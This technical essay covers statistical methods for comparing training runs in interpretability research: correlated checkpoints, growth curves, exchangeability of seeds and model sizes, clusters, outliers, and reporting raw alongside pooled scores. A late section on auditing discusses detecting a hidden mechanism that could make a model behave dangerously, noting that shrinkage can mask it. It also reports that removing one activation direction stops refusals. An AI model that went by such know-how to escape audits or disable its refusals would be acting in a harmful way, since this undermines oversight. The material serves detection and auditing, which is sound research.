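The effective number $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent measurements that would give the same precision. With 16 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, it is $16/14.5$, or about 1.1. Averaging all 16 lowers the standard error by only 5% compared with using one. Treating the checkpoints as independent would give a standard error almost four times too small.

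Neighbouring checkpoints are usually more strongly correlated than distant ones. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between checkpoints two apart, and so on, the 16 checkpoints provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found the same problem when they repeatedly asked language models to estimate the coefficients of a regression. The errors in different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. By the formula above, even at a correlation of 0.92, 20 answers are equivalent to only 1.08 independent ones.

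### Averaging curves that rise at different times

Suppose the score of one run's strongest previous-token head jumps from 0 to 0.80 at step 512, and the score in another run makes the same jump at step 2,000. The average curve rises to 0.40 at step 512 and stays there until step 2,000, when it rises to 0.80, even though neither run has a plateau at 0.40.

Partial pooling of the curves has the same flaw. With a shrinkage weight of 0.5, the late run's estimated curve would rise to 0.20 at step 512, although that run's head hadn't yet begun to change.

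A growth-curve model avoids this by pooling the features of the curve instead of its height at each step. One common choice is an S-shaped curve,

$$y_j(x)=\frac{P_j}{1+\exp\left(-(x-m_j)/b_j\right)}+e_j(x),$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of the training step, $P_j$ is run $j$'s final height, $m_j$ is the time at which it reaches half that height, and $b_j$ sets how gradual the rise is. The three values vary from run to run around population means. Extra checkpoints make a run's values more precise, but each run still provides only one set.

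In the example, the rise times average about step 1,010 on the logarithmic scale. A weight of 0.5 moves the late run's estimated rise from step 2,000 to about step 1,420, and its curve keeps its full height and sharp rise.

### Timing and position in Trott's experiment

Trott's study of 36 Pythia runs provides real curves of this kind. Trott first asks what it would mean for two networks to have the same mechanism and proposes five axes of correspondence.

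| Axis | Components correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | are in a similar place, such as the same layer |
| Relational | interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space |

Trott thinks the functional axis is probably the only strictly necessary one. The others describe how far the similarity extends. Induction heads correspond on four of the axes: they do the same job, form at similar times, work with a previous-token head and tend to occur at similar relative depths.

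The experiment tested when and where heads that attend to the previous token appear. Trott gave the networks ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and followed the strongest such head in each run over training. In the 14M runs, all ten stories gave very similar curves, so the choice of text adds little noise. Shrinkage would therefore barely change these curves, and a population model is useful mainly for describing how the runs vary.

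Curves from different sizes had an average correlation of 0.95, nearly as high as the 0.99 between seeds of one size. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because two curves with the same shape correlate perfectly even if one is twice as high.

The timing is also less precise than the correlations suggest. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so runs whose heads formed at different times in that interval would seem to change together. Trott used only a few later checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of heads that may help models interpret ambiguous words, examines nine 14M seeds at all 154 checkpoints. It tracks later training in more detail but has the same gap before step 1,000.

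Position was less consistent than timing, with the heads in the 14M runs split between layers 3 and 4. The seeds are still exchangeable, since nobody could say beforehand which ones would use layer 3. But the average layer is a poor summary, because a value like 3.5 doesn't correspond to any layer.

Trott's experiment supports correspondence in timing between heads in different networks. Trott considers functional correspondence essential, but measured only where the heads attend and did not test whether they do the same job in each network.

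Like HRFs, these curves differ in timing as well as height, but Degras and Lindquist's model lets only the amplitude differ between stimulus conditions. With model sizes in place of conditions, it could describe the higher peak of larger models but not their earlier, steeper rise. The growth-curve model has separate values for peak height, timing and steepness.

### Model sizes

Trott quantified these differences by regressing the onset, slope and peak of each run's attention separately on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The onset was the earliest step at which attention rose sharply, averaged over several definitions of "sharply". The slope was that of a straight line fitted to the run's attention against the logarithm of the training step, and the peak was the highest attention value.

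Onset, slope and peak all changed with model size. The coefficients were −0.18 for onset (standard error 0.05), 0.01 for slope (0.003) and 0.07 for peak (0.01). If Trott measured onset on the same logarithmic scale as size, the onset coefficient implies that attention in the 410M models began to rise after about 54% as many steps as in the 14M models.

A researcher who knows the sizes should therefore expect different values from a 14M run and a 410M run. The runs may still be exchangeable after adjustment for size. For run $j$ of size $s$, a suitable model for the true value is

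$$\theta_{js}=a+b\log P_s+g_s+u_{js},$$

where $P_s$ is the number of parameters, $g_s$ is the amount by which that size as a whole departs from the line, and $u_{js}$ is the run's own deviation. The model pulls a noisy run towards the value expected for its size instead of the mean of all runs.

Suppose half of the runs are small, with an average peak of 0.60, and half are large, with an average of 0.90. Within each size, the true peaks have a variance of 0.0025, and the noise variance is also 0.0025. Without an adjustment for size, the difference between the two groups raises the apparent between-run variance to 0.025. The shrinkage weight is then 0.91, and pooling reduces the expected squared error by only 9%. With the adjustment, the weight is 0.50 and pooling reduces the error by 50%.

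The term $g_s$ matters because Trott's 36 runs include only four sizes. If the 160M models tend to peak higher than the line predicts, all nine seeds at that size will share the deviation. More seeds would make the average for each size more precise but provide little new information about the trend. Training one run at each of several new sizes would improve the estimate of the trend more.

### Does the same seed number mean anything?

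Trott's regressions include a random intercept for seed, which allows the four runs with seed 7, one at each model size, to share a deviation from the trend. In most studies, grouping runs this way would be a mistake, like assuming that participant 7 is the same person in four different experiments. The initial weights of a 14M model and a 410M model can't correspond one to one, even if the same seed generated both.

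Data order partly justifies grouping runs by seed number. Van der Wal and colleagues released a shuffled dataset for each seed number, so runs of different sizes with the same number probably saw the same text in the same order. A random intercept for seed would then represent the effect of that order, not of the whole run, which also depends on model size and initial weights.

Including the intercept probably didn't change Trott's results much. If data order has no effect, the intercept's variance should be close to zero, and the model becomes an ordinary regression on 36 runs. Using the intercept to pool individual estimates is riskier. A high score for seed 7 at 14M would then raise the estimate for seed 7 at 410M, which makes sense only if data order affects both sizes in a similar way. The 160M runs with separate seeds for data and weights could help test whether data order has any effect.

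### Fine-tuned variants

A fine-tuned variant starts from its parent's weights, so two variants of one model tend to share whatever is unusual about that model. In a tree-structured model, a variant's true score is its parent's score plus a change:

$$\theta_{\text{variant}}=\theta_{\text{parent}}+d,\qquad d\sim N(0,v^2).$$

Variants of variants add further branches. The more of their ancestry two models share, the more strongly their scores correlate.

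Suppose base models' scores have a variance of 0.02 and fine-tuning adds a variance of 0.005. The scores of two variants of the same base model then have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for checkpoints, ten such variants provide as much information about variants in general as 1.2 unrelated ones.

The tree also changes what each score shrinks towards. Suppose the mean over all models is 0.40 and a parent's true score is 0.70. One of its variants has a measured score of 0.60, with a noise variance of 0.0225. Simple pooling would lower the variant's estimate to 0.51, towards the mean of all models, while the tree-structured model would raise it to 0.68, towards its parent's score.

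A tree with independent changes can still miss changes that unrelated models share. Kishino and colleagues measured how quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, changed the probabilities that models gave to the 10,000 texts. The changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models and 0.67 among nine models chosen regardless of family, so quantization affects even unrelated models in similar ways.

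Instruction tuning may also have similar effects on different models. If so, the shrinkage model needs a term for the tuning procedure as well as for the models' family tree, or it will count the same change many times as independent evidence. Researchers may not know the whole tree, because developers don't always state which model they started from.

### General laws or single models

Whether the population matters depends on the purpose of the research. Trott borrows psychology's distinction between nomothetic research, which looks for general laws, and idiographic research, which describes individual cases. One possible objection to Trott's project is that interpretability is idiographic, so researchers need not worry whether a finding generalises.

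Trott accepts that this would follow, but argues that the field mostly aims for general claims. Universal circuits would also make the field's task more manageable. Trott quotes an earlier paper, which suggested that researchers could build something like a periodic table of features if features were universal, but would otherwise have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models didn't change too often.

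Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in every new model, which would remove the need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still want to know what makes two models alike, and would need a common vocabulary to compare the results.

Pooling can serve both purposes, but each requires different parts of the output. A general claim about a recipe concerns the population mean $\mu$ and the between-run variance. Someone auditing one deployed model needs that model's own $\theta_j$, and other runs may do little to improve its estimate if prompts are easy to obtain. In the six-run example, using 100 times as many prompts would raise the shrinkage weight from 0.44 to 0.99. Other runs help an auditor most when each measurement takes a lot of time or compute, or when the relevant prompts are rare.

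### Released models

Most developers don't release several seeds of a model, so a researcher who wants to make claims about language models in general may have to pool whatever models are public. Trott points out that these are not a representative sample of possible models, because research and commercial interests determine which ones exist. Cognitive science has a similar problem because it relies on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Averaging over public models also gives extra weight to the families with the most releases.

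Without random sampling, researchers have to judge exchangeability from what they know. A commenter on Gelman's blog post gives the example of a medical trial from a large database. Someone who knows nothing else about the trial can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial in the database. Once they learn it is a phase 2 trial, they should compare it only with other phase 2 trials. A researcher who knows a model's size, developer and parent has similar reasons not to treat it as exchangeable with every other public model.

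Climate scientists also have to combine models that aren't a random sample. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) leaves out each climate model in turn and predicts its results from the others. It finds no evidence against exchangeability, though with few models such a test would detect only large violations.

Leaving out one language model at a time would be too easy a test, since a close relative might remain in the data. Leaving out a whole family, including every size and variant, would better show whether the pooled estimates apply to models from other developers.

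## Runs that fall into clusters or stand apart

Ten runs that differ only in their seed are exchangeable even if seven of them solve a task one way and three another. But the usual shrinkage model also assumes that the runs' true scores follow a single bell curve, which exchangeability doesn't guarantee. The reappearance rates of SAE features, for example, cluster near 0 and 1.

### Performance in two clusters

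The best evidence that runs can form clusters comes from measurements of performance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add, using 200 seeds at each model size. The numbers had up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that did badly. A counting task with 250 seeds per size also produced two groups.

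As the models grew, their mean accuracy at addition rose fairly smoothly, but the most common outcome jumped from failure to success. A gradual change in the share of successful runs is enough to cause this jump. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the mean rises only a little, but the most common outcome switches. In the counting task, mean accuracy fell over some range of model widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

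An answer counts toward accuracy only if every digit is right, and a strict cutoff like this can make runs that vary continuously look like two groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token, which has no cutoff, and the runs still formed clusters.

They found the same pattern in the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around or above that level. The losses at 10% also formed two clusters, and a test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution had a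 single peak (p < 0.001). These copies share most of their starting weights, so they represent retrained versions of one model rather than complete training runs.

The distribution of loss on the training text across runs had a single, nearly symmetric peak. A bell curve may therefore fit one measurement of a set of runs but be badly wrong for another.

### Different mechanisms for the same task

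These results all concern behaviour, but runs that behave alike can still differ internally. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained networks with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 numbers. The networks learned to do this perfectly, but when the researchers removed the second attention layer, accuracy either stayed near 100% or fell to about zero. In one experiment with 100 seeds, 26% of the networks needed the second layer. An attribution score for that layer would be close to 1 in those runs and close to 0 in the rest, so the mean of about 0.26 would not describe any of the runs.

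Only the networks that used both layers could sort longer lists. A small change to the initial weights moved every run into one cluster. The weights in both layers normally started with a scale of 0.010. Raising this to 0.013 in the second layer made every network depend on that layer, while raising it to 0.012 in the first layer instead meant that no network depended on the second.

The split is partly due to how Gatmiry and colleagues scored the networks, since they counted a whole list as wrong if one number was misplaced. When scored only on numbers whose successor was the next integer, most of the networks that needed the second layer still got these right without it, but a minority didn't. In a related task, making change with coins, dependence on the second layer varied much more continuously between runs.

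Larger models can split in a similar way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements step by step. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar procedure to determine the rest of the arrangement. Both kinds appeared even when the runs differed only in the order of their training data, and GPT-2 models split about evenly.

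Some clusters come partly from known differences between runs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to judge strings of parentheses. All reached at least 99% accuracy, but they split into clusters on a new kind of string. Most either counted the parentheses or checked their nesting, and a small third cluster relied on the first symbol. The models had 18 combinations of settings, and those with a single layer never learned to check nesting. A shrinkage model should include such settings as predictors before adding clusters.

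The same experiment shows how an average can hide an effect. Two kinds of attention head were common in models that checked nesting. When the researchers made all heads spread their attention evenly, models with one kind followed the nesting rule less often and models with the other kind more often. If this change had an effect of −0.30 in half the runs and +0.30 in the other half, the mean effect would be zero.

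The ten Pythia runs with 160 million parameters provide a test on ordinary language-model training. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many attention heads carry the answer when the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They replaced the outputs of a few heads with those from a prompt that required the other name, and counted the set as sufficient if this changed the answer more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. All ten runs were 91% to 99% accurate.

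The 90% cutoff turns a continuous success rate into a whole number, so these counts don't necessarily correspond to clusters of runs. Across runs, the best single head succeeded on 23.6% to 99.4% of prompts. A run's count can also change during training. In one run, the best head's success rate fell from a peak of 93% to 29% while task accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

Apparent clusters can also disappear when researchers describe the mechanism more abstractly. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks use for it, one that needs multiplication and one that needs only absolute values. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) finds the same disc-shaped pattern of activations in both kinds of trained network, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular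 Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same abstract algorithm.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three small networks from different seeds and found that each relied on a three-dimensional subspace of its activations. The subspaces were almost perpendicular, but after a change of coordinates the activity in them had a correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman also found subspaces with matching roles in six language models performing the name task that He and colleagues used. Runs may therefore use different heads and still share a computation, so a researcher has to say whether the score measures the heads or the computation.

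### Shrinkage with two clusters

Suppose a component has a true score of 0.80 in three quarters of runs and 0 in the rest, and that each measurement has a standard error of 0.25. The population mean is 0.60, the between-run variance is $0.75\times0.25\times0.80^2=0.12$, and the noise variance is 0.0625. The normal model gives a shrinkage weight of 0.66, so a run measured at 0.10 gets an estimate of 0.27.

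A two-cluster model first calculates the probability that the run belongs to each cluster. A measurement of 0.10 is about 47 times as likely from a run with a true score of 0 as from one with a true score of 0.80. The higher cluster is three times as common, which reduces the odds to about 16 to 1, so the run has a 94% chance of belonging to the lower cluster. Its estimate is the average of the two true scores weighted by these probabilities, which is $0.06\times0.80$, or 0.05.

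| Measured score | Normal model | Two-cluster model | Chance of a true score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.80 | Above 99% |

The estimate of 0.60 in the middle row minimises the expected squared error, but no run has that true score. The probability in the last column is more useful for that row.

Normal shrinkage still lowers the average squared error from 0.0625 to 0.041, although the two-cluster model lowers it further, to 0.022. Normal shrinkage halves the error in the larger cluster but raises it by 11% in the smaller one, where the estimates would be more accurate without pooling.

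Real clusters also have some spread. A mixture model gives each cluster $k$ its own share $\pi_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and variance $t_k^2$:

$$\theta_j\sim\sum_k\pi_k\,N(\mu_k,t_k^2),\qquad \tilde\theta_j=\sum_k P(k\mid y_j)\left[\mu_k+w_k(y_j-\mu_k)\right],\qquad w_k=\frac{t_k^2}{t_k^2+s^2}.$$

Each run's estimate is an average of the ordinary shrinkage estimates for the clusters, weighted by the run's probability of belonging to each. The spike-and-slab prior for features is a mixture of this kind. A handful of runs is too few to determine the shape of such a mixture. If two clusters make up 75% and 25% of the population, there is an 18% chance that a sample of six runs includes none from the smaller one.

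### How many runs reveal a second cluster

The dip test, which Zhao and colleagues used, checks whether a set of scores could come from a distribution with one peak. As *Sparse clusterability* explains, it calculates the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest one-peaked distribution:

$$D=\min_{G\ \text{one-peaked}}\ \max_x\,|F(x)-G(x)|.$$

The dip test assumes very little about the shape of the population, but it is weak when clusters overlap. Two equally common bell curves with the same standard deviation combine into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In simulations with 31,000 points, *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* found that the test became significant only once the centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart.

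In the two-cluster example, the centres are 3.2 standard errors apart. But the clusters are unequal, and the distribution of measured scores dips only 14% below its smaller peak. The dip test would need tens of thousands of runs to detect this.

Another measure, the bimodality coefficient, is roughly (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis. Values above 0.555 suggest two peaks. In the example it would be about 0.51, so it would miss the clusters no matter how many runs there were. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends using both measures, because neither is perfectly sensitive and specific.

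Testing whether two bell curves fit the scores better than one is more sensitive than the dip test, because it uses the whole shape of the distribution. In the example it would need about fifty runs. Unlike the dip test, though, it can give a false sign of two clusters when the population has a single peak but is lopsided, because two bell curves may fit that shape better than one curve does.

Adding prompts to each run helps separate the clusters much more than adding runs does. About six times as many prompts would cut the standard error from 0.25 to 0.10, which would put the clusters eight standard errors apart.

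| Method | Runs needed, standard error 0.25 | Runs needed, standard error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve against two | About 50 | About 10, if both clusters appear |
| Dip test | Tens of thousands | About 100 |

These numbers apply only to this example. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, note that no firmly established method exists for calculating in advance how much data a cluster analysis needs, and they use simulations instead. A researcher planning a study of runs could also simulate data, based on a guess at the clusters and the noise.

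With only a few seeds, a gap between scores is a reason to train more runs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes image models trained from the same starting weights with five different data orders. In two of the set-ups, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the rest on all three tests with new kinds of images. The gap could reflect two clusters or a few unlucky runs.

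### Runs that stand apart

The two outliers in PolyPythias, the set of fifty Pythia runs, are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. To find them, van der Wal and colleagues took four benchmarks on which all the models did better than guessing, standardised the final accuracies of the ten seeds at each size, and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean.

The rule can miss outliers because they also affect the mean and standard deviation. If eight of ten runs have the same score and the other two are equally bad, neither of the two can be more than two standard deviations below the mean. Something similar happens in the 410M runs. A regression that reproduces their average standardised scores almost exactly gives seed 4 a value of −2.80 and the eight ordinary seeds values between 0.29 and 0.49. Seed 3 is well below the ordinary seeds, but its value is only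 −0.57, so a rule based on the average would have missed it.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for signs of trouble in the weights. They calculated 14 statistics of the weights and biases at each checkpoint, such as their average size, and fitted a model that assigns every checkpoint to one of five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order. Both outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one, and they began to differ from the other runs long before their accuracy fell. Predicting a run's final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the method isn't yet a practical early warning.

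Outliers also make pooling worse for ordinary runs. *Detecting subject-specific activations using fuzzy clustering* explains that one unusual subject in an fMRI study moves the group mean and inflates the variance, which can hide a real effect. Suppose seven runs score 0.61, 0.66, 0.73, 0.80, 0.87, 0.94 and 0.99, with a standard error of 0.10. Their mean is 0.80, and the shrinkage weight on each run's own score is about 0.50. Adding an eighth run that scores 0.10 lowers the mean to 0.71 and raises the weight to 0.87, so the model shrinks the seven ordinary scores much less.

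A heavy-tailed prior reduces this problem by shrinking outlying runs less. With a Student's t prior that has three degrees of freedom, a centre of 0.80 and a scale of 0.10, a run measured at 0.70 gets an estimate of 0.75, the same as with a normal prior that has the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.10. But the run at 0.10 gets 0.16 instead of 0.45. If the researcher fixes the degrees of freedom in advance, the t prior needs hardly more runs than the normal prior, because each has only a centre and a scale to estimate. Ten runs are too few to estimate the degrees of freedom as well.

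A heavy-tailed distribution suits isolated outliers, but a mixture model is a better fit when runs form groups. A researcher who knows what failed runs look like can also give them their own component in the mixture. *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies* suggests this for studies of learning, where adding a simple model for people who learn nothing keeps them from distorting the group's estimates. For training runs, that component could cover scores near zero.

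### The usual result and the particular model

Whether an outlying run is a nuisance depends on what is being estimated. One possibility is the usual result of a kind of training. fMRI researchers often want the equivalent for people, and their software can give outlying subjects less weight when it estimates the group mean. *Two Anatomically and Computationally Distinct Learning Signals Predict Changes to Stimulus-Outcome Associations* used this option for 22 volunteers. When runs fall into two clusters, the mean is a poor estimate even of the usual result. It is better to report the share of runs in each cluster and the typical score within each. These shares are uncertain when there are few runs. For example, two failures in ten runs are consistent with a failure rate from 3% to 56%.

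The other estimand is what one model contains, for example whether it has a hidden mechanism that could make it behave dangerously. The case for shrinkage here is that raw scores produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor scores 100 models, and each score has a standard error of 0.20. One model has the mechanism and a true score of 0.60, and the others have a true score of 0. If any score above 0.40 raises an alarm, about two of the 99 harmless models will raise one by chance.

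False alarms are even more common when researchers search for the best-looking result. He et al. tested claims that a small set of attention heads is sufficient in GPT-2 models, choosing among many candidate sets on the same 100 prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, the raw estimates supported it 38% of the time.

Shrinkage can hide the one model that matters. In the example with 100 models, the raw score of the model with the mechanism has an 84% chance of raising an alarm. Normal shrinkage gives each model's own score a weight of only 0.08, because the models hardly differ on average. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.05, so there are practically no alarms, false or real. The total squared error is still lower than without pooling, but that does little to help an auditor find the model with the mechanism.

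In a two-cluster model where one run in 100 is expected to have the mechanism, a score of 0.60 has a 48% chance of being real, which is a reason to test the run again. With four times as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.10, and another score of 0.60 would leave almost no doubt that the effect is real. But this only works if the auditor included the second cluster, and reference runs provide no evidence about a mechanism that none of them has.

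Exchangeability is also doubtful in an audit. The auditor may have picked the model because something about it seemed odd, or may suspect that its developer trained it differently. Shrinking its score towards those of ordinary runs assumes that the model resembles them, which is part of what the audit is supposed to find out.

 

An auditor can avoid these problems by relying on more data from the audited model. He and colleagues show that this is often practical. Their test uses only data from the audited model, drawing new prompts until the evidence for a claim is strong enough, and it accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time. On seven instruction-tuned models, it confirmed 220 of 223 claims, mostly about which heads are sufficient, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. In five models, 120 to 200 prompts were enough to confirm that removing a single direction from the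 activations stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Borderline claims need many more prompts, since halving the distance to the cutoff takes about four times as many.

Other runs are still useful in an audit because they can show that a score is unusual. The audited model's own data can then show whether the score is real.

### Reporting raw and pooled estimates together

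Since the two estimands need different numbers, a study of several runs should report both. A suitable rule has five steps.

1. Decide which runs failed before calculating any feature scores, and report the failed runs too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) does this for eight seeds, three of which trained badly. It separates them by how well they predict text, because broken models can look deceptively easy to interpret.
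2. Give each run's raw score and standard error next to its pooled estimate.
3. Calculate how far each raw score is from the median, in units of 1.48 times the median absolute deviation. For a bell curve this unit equals the standard deviation, but a few outliers barely affect it. Flag runs more than three units away.
4. Fit a second model with a heavy-tailed prior or two clusters. Flag runs whose two pooled estimates differ by more than half a standard error.
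5. For flagged runs, treat the raw score as the main result and collect more prompts before drawing conclusions.

The table shows the rule applied to four of the eight runs from the outlier example. The normal model uses all eight runs, and the heavy-tailed prior has a centre of 0.80 and a scale of 0.10.

| Raw score (standard error 0.10) | Normal model | Heavy-tailed prior | Distance from median | Flag |
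|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.2 | None |
| 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.8 | Models disagree |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −3.5 | Far from the other runs |

The run at 0.61 isn't unusual. It was flagged because the outlier inflates the between-run variance in the normal model, so the model barely shrinks this run's estimate.
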